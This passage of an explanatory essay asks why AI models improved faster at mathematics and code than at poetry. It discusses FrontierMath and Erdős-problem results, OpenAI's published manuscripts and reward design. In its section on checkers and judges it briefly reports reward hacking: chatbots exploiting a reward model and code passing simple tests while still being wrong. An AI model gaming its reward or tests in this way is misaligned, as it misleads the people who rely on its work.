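Most of these studies used open models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the base model and can't afford long training runs on a large one. DeepSeek's base model was far larger, and leading companies probably train for much longer and on more varied tasks. A larger model has learned more methods. It can also solve more hard problems at least occasionally, which gives RLVR more successes to reinforce. Studies of smaller models are therefore weak evidence about how much the training can improve a leading model's reasoning, though they are good evidence about how the training works.

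The comparison at large $k$ also counts base-model solutions that most people could never use. Someone who asks a question a thousand times and gets one correct answer has to pick it out from 999 wrong ones. A rare success may still be valuable if a program can check the answers, as it can with code or a formal proof, but otherwise it is of little use.

The line between selecting and adding is also less clear for long problems. Suppose a problem needs ten separate ideas, and the base model has a 5% chance of using each one at the right moment. If these chances are independent, it will solve the problem about once in ten trillion attempts, which is too rare for any test to detect. If practice on shorter problems raises each chance to 90%, the model will solve the long one about 35% of the time. Training only made the base model's existing ideas more likely, but by the usual test, pass@k, the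 model has gained an ability, because the base model would never have combined all ten in any realistic number of attempts.

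## Why have mathematics and code improved faster than poetry?

Between mid-2025 and late 2026, models got much better at the long problems common in research mathematics, which need many ideas in the right order. Chatbots' poems changed too, but Katha Pollitt was still bored by the poem she got from ChatGPT in 2026.

### From 5% to 97.6% on research-level problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs the FrontierMath mathematics test. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 problems written by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a single problem can take an expert weeks to solve. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private, and each has a definite answer, so a model's response can be marked right or wrong.

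| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The article also reports that Astra then solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

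The two versions of the test are not quite comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems that Epoch corrected in June 2026 and 7 that it removed. If some of these had wrong reference answers, the early scores were too low. But even if all 19 were impossible to get right, that would explain at most about 40 percentage points of the rise, because Epoch scored the original version on 48 problems.

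OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used for testing, so its models might score well because those problems leaked into their training. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. A leak would have produced a higher score on the 28. Epoch found that GPT-5.2 Pro also did better on the unseen problems, though neither result covers Astra.

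Every Tier 4 problem has a solution that its author knows. A model that solves one has probably combined known methods in a way that no source shows, which is novel reasoning. But the test can't show whether a model can find a method that no mathematician has found.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and 652 of those listed on erdosproblems.com were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, chose 68 he considered especially interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test built from these 68 problems. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers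 from 2022 or earlier.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also disproved a third statement, but Epoch didn't count it because the attempt cost $405. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, which cost more than $220,000 in total.

One of the five is the first problem on Erdős's list, which goes back to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. {1, 2, 4, 8} is such a set, and so is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number, $N$, can be in a set of $n$ numbers. He conjectured that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

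$$N \ge c \cdot 2^n$$

for every such set. The ratio $N/2^n$ is 0.5 for the first example and about 0.44 for the second, and the best earlier construction had brought it down to 0.22. Astra proved that the ratio can be as close to zero as you like, so Erdős was wrong. Its proof doesn't say how large the set has to be.

Another is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about networks of points joined by lines. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that a network of $n$ points with more than $(k-2)n/2$ lines contains every tree with $k$ points. For $k = 3$, the only tree is two lines that share a point. Six points allow at most three lines that don't share a point, so any network with four lines must contain this tree.

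Astra's proof counts one thing in two ways. Put the points in some order, $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and look for positions $j$ where a line joins $v_1$ to $v_j$. If the network has $m$ lines, then over all possible orders there are exactly $2m(n-1)!$ such cases. A separate argument shows that a network lacking some tree with $k$ points can have at most $(k-2)\,n!$ of them. Therefore

$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

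and a network with more lines than this must contain the tree.

Counting in two ways is a standard technique that students learn early. The new part was the choice of what to count, which mathematicians had failed to find for 64 years. One could call this a new combination of known procedures or a new method, and it would be hard to agree on which.

Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious for the same reason. An open problem has no published solution to memorise, but a small change to an existing method may be enough to solve even a famous one. They say it can take experts a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. However, they report that Astra's four proofs of one theorem seem to contain three distinct arguments, which would be odd if it had been recalling a single memorised argument.

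Mathematicians have found recycled ideas in other AI results. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Failing to cite sources is a serious fault in a mathematician, but the model's reasoning would still be novel if it combined those ideas in a way not found in the papers.

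The low score on the Erdős test may understate what Astra can do, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

The score also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's running tally, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

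### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of related results. A model it hadn't released did most of the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. That is fewer than one family for every ten problems, but it isn't a success rate, because a family can cover several problems and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

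*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists some major claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another manuscript claims that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

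Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some serious errors and worries most about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

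A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the claim in the paper. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs.

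OpenAI made more claims on 26 October. It published a proof, in every number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn. It also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката и физиката* (2026) says that both have Lean versions and that three computer scientists will lead an outside check of the disproof. OpenAI has withheld a third proof, 1,147 pages long, on the foundations of quantum physics until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot assess it yet.

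Taken together, the results that have passed a Lean check are good evidence of reasoning that no source had laid out. Specialists still had to judge how many contained a method found in no source, and they had barely started reading the results.

### Choosing the question

All these tests give the model a problem to solve. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, a result used to prove a larger theorem, is often much harder than proving it. He describes his research as a search for the simplest situation in which mathematicians' understanding fails. A model could solve all 68 Erdős problems without showing that it can find such situations.

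But AI may already be posing mathematical questions as well as answering them. Some of the questions in the manuscripts are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. They suspect that the model did, and OpenAI didn't answer when a journalist asked. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) goes further and predicts that AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians. Baker is a mathematician, so his opinion is informed, but it is still a forecast.

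Evidence from other sciences is less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit the idea that an agent can build and run an experiment more reliably than it can judge what makes one worth publishing.

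Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of judgement in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* by turning 4,760 scientific advances into questions. GPT-5.4 picked the technical approach behind an advance from a list of options 79.2% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. It was right only 49.1% of the time when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, and would have done better by always answering no.

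That second figure is hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 did little better on advances from before its training data ended, which it might have read about. Some of the false claims were slightly altered versions of true ones, so the questions may partly test whether a model can spot a changed detail in a very narrow claim. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approach instead of choosing from a list, it scored only 5 out of 10, mostly because its ideas, though plausible, weren't the ones scientists went on to use.

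### A checker for proofs and a judge for poems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Lean does this for mathematical proofs. It takes little compute, can check millions of attempts, and accepts any correct proof, however odd. Raters tend to reject odd poems, even when the poems are good.

Without such a checker, mathematics is as slow to judge as poetry. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, which asked for proofs in ordinary prose and needed 30 expert referees to mark 39 submissions. Epoch had a checker, so no mathematician had to read any of its more than 170 failed attempts at Erdős problems.

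In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" that a chatbot soon learns to exploit, and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke (quoted in Willison, 2024).

A little algebra shows why a faulty judge matters so much. Suppose a poem's real quality is $q$, and a reward model gives it the score $s = q + e$, where $e$ is an error. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and each follows a bell curve around zero, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then the expected quality of a poem with score $s$ is

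$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, a poem that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better, and the other 1.5 points are error. For a proof checker, $\sigma_e$ is close to zero, so nearly all of a higher score reflects better quality. Training makes the problem worse than the formula suggests, because a reward model's errors are systematic. If it overrates wistful endings, the chatbot will learn to write them.

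Code is harder to check than proofs but easier to check than poems. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded models for passing two simple tests, but a developer can always add more tests. Karpathy listed rewriting Java code in Python among the things that are hard to reward, yet a developer can check much of that work by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Whether a task is checkable therefore depends partly on how much work people have put into building a check, and nobody has built one for poems that a poet would trust.

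OpenAI's manuscripts offer a small test of this explanation, because Lean can check their proofs but not their prose. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. The same model thus seems to have produced some important proofs but explained some of them very badly. However, OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, so it may not have tried to make them readable.

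### Money, caution and experience

Nathan Lambert, who helps train the open model OLMo, gives several other reasons in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, one of them commercial. He says no company is ready to give up any ability in mathematics or code for slightly better prose, because better prose isn't where the money in AI is. His example is GPT-4.5, which by most accounts wrote a little better than its predecessors, but which OpenAI withdrew almost immediately because it was slow and expensive to run.

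Companies' priorities clearly matter. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software engineering, though programs can check answers in both. But priorities can't be the whole explanation. People wanted writing from the start, as the customer requests behind InstructGPT show, and nobody pays much for a solution to an Erdős problem. Such a solution does bring a company prestige, because a proof checker has confirmed it, whereas a company that announced a great poem could point only to critics' opinions.

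Lambert also blames caution. Developers train chatbots to stay neutral on sensitive subjects and avoid strong opinions, while the best writing often has a clear point of view. He would expect a wackier model such as Grok to write better. Pollitt's experience with Grok doesn't support him, but that is one reader and one chatbot. Caution is a good explanation for a dull essay on abortion but a poor one for a dull poem about laundry, which isn't a sensitive subject.

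His point about averages is more convincing. A company tunes a chatbot for a typical user, and users disagree about good writing, so the training favours writing that few people object to. Good prose can also take longer to read. Companies often pay raters by the item, so a rater in a hurry has a reason to prefer the answer that is easier to read. Both are reasons why the judge of taste makes errors, so they support the argument about rewards.

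A different view is that a machine can't write well because it hasn't lived. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that writing takes a subjective kind of intelligence as well as the objective kind that solves equations, and that language models lack the subjective kind. This may be true of the best poems, but it doesn't explain why OLMo's fiction became flatter during tuning, since the model had no more experience of life before tuning than after. Guidance on form also brought GPT-5.2's Korean poems close to human ones when literature students judged how natural they seemed, though it gave the model no experience of life. However, a poem can seem natural and still lack substance.

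Mathematics may also seem to have improved faster partly because its progress is easier to measure. A rise from 5% to 97.6% is clear, but poetry has no comparable scale. Ordinary readers already preferred ChatGPT-3.5's poems to those of famous poets, so their ratings had little room to rise, and the experts who could notice an improvement have mostly judged only a handful of poems each. Pollitt's experience suggests that the poems have improved. She thought dozens of magazines would probably publish the poem she disliked, but it would be hard to say that about the jingle ChatGPT had given her about a year earlier.

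### Can training improve the writing itself?

If the reward is the problem, developers can try to improve it. One option is to keep a learned judge and let the model reason before it writes. DeepSeek did something close to this in the last stage of training R1, but only briefly, so that the model wouldn't learn to exploit the judge.

Another approach is to replace one vague judgement with a rubric, a list of smaller questions that a second model can answer more reliably. For a letter of complaint, the questions might be whether it states the problem, names a deadline and avoids insults. A letter that passes all three is probably decent. But a haiku could pass questions about its syllables, season and image from nature and still be lifeless. More questions would help up to a point, but someone has to write them, and critics find it hardest to list the quality that makes a poem worth reading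 twice.

Getting better at mathematics doesn't seem to make a model better at writing. R1-Zero became strong at competition mathematics but still wrote poorly. Training OLMo on checkable answers barely changed the style its stories had after preference tuning. Neither model is recent, and larger ones may gain more, for instance by using their reasoning to plan a poem or identify a cliché.

Lambert thinks the problem is solvable. Some companies already take more care over prose, including, he says, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with its Kimi K2 models. He expects that someone will eventually pay for a model built only to write, which would mean redoing all of post-training. He doesn't expect even that model to come close to the best human writers within a few years.
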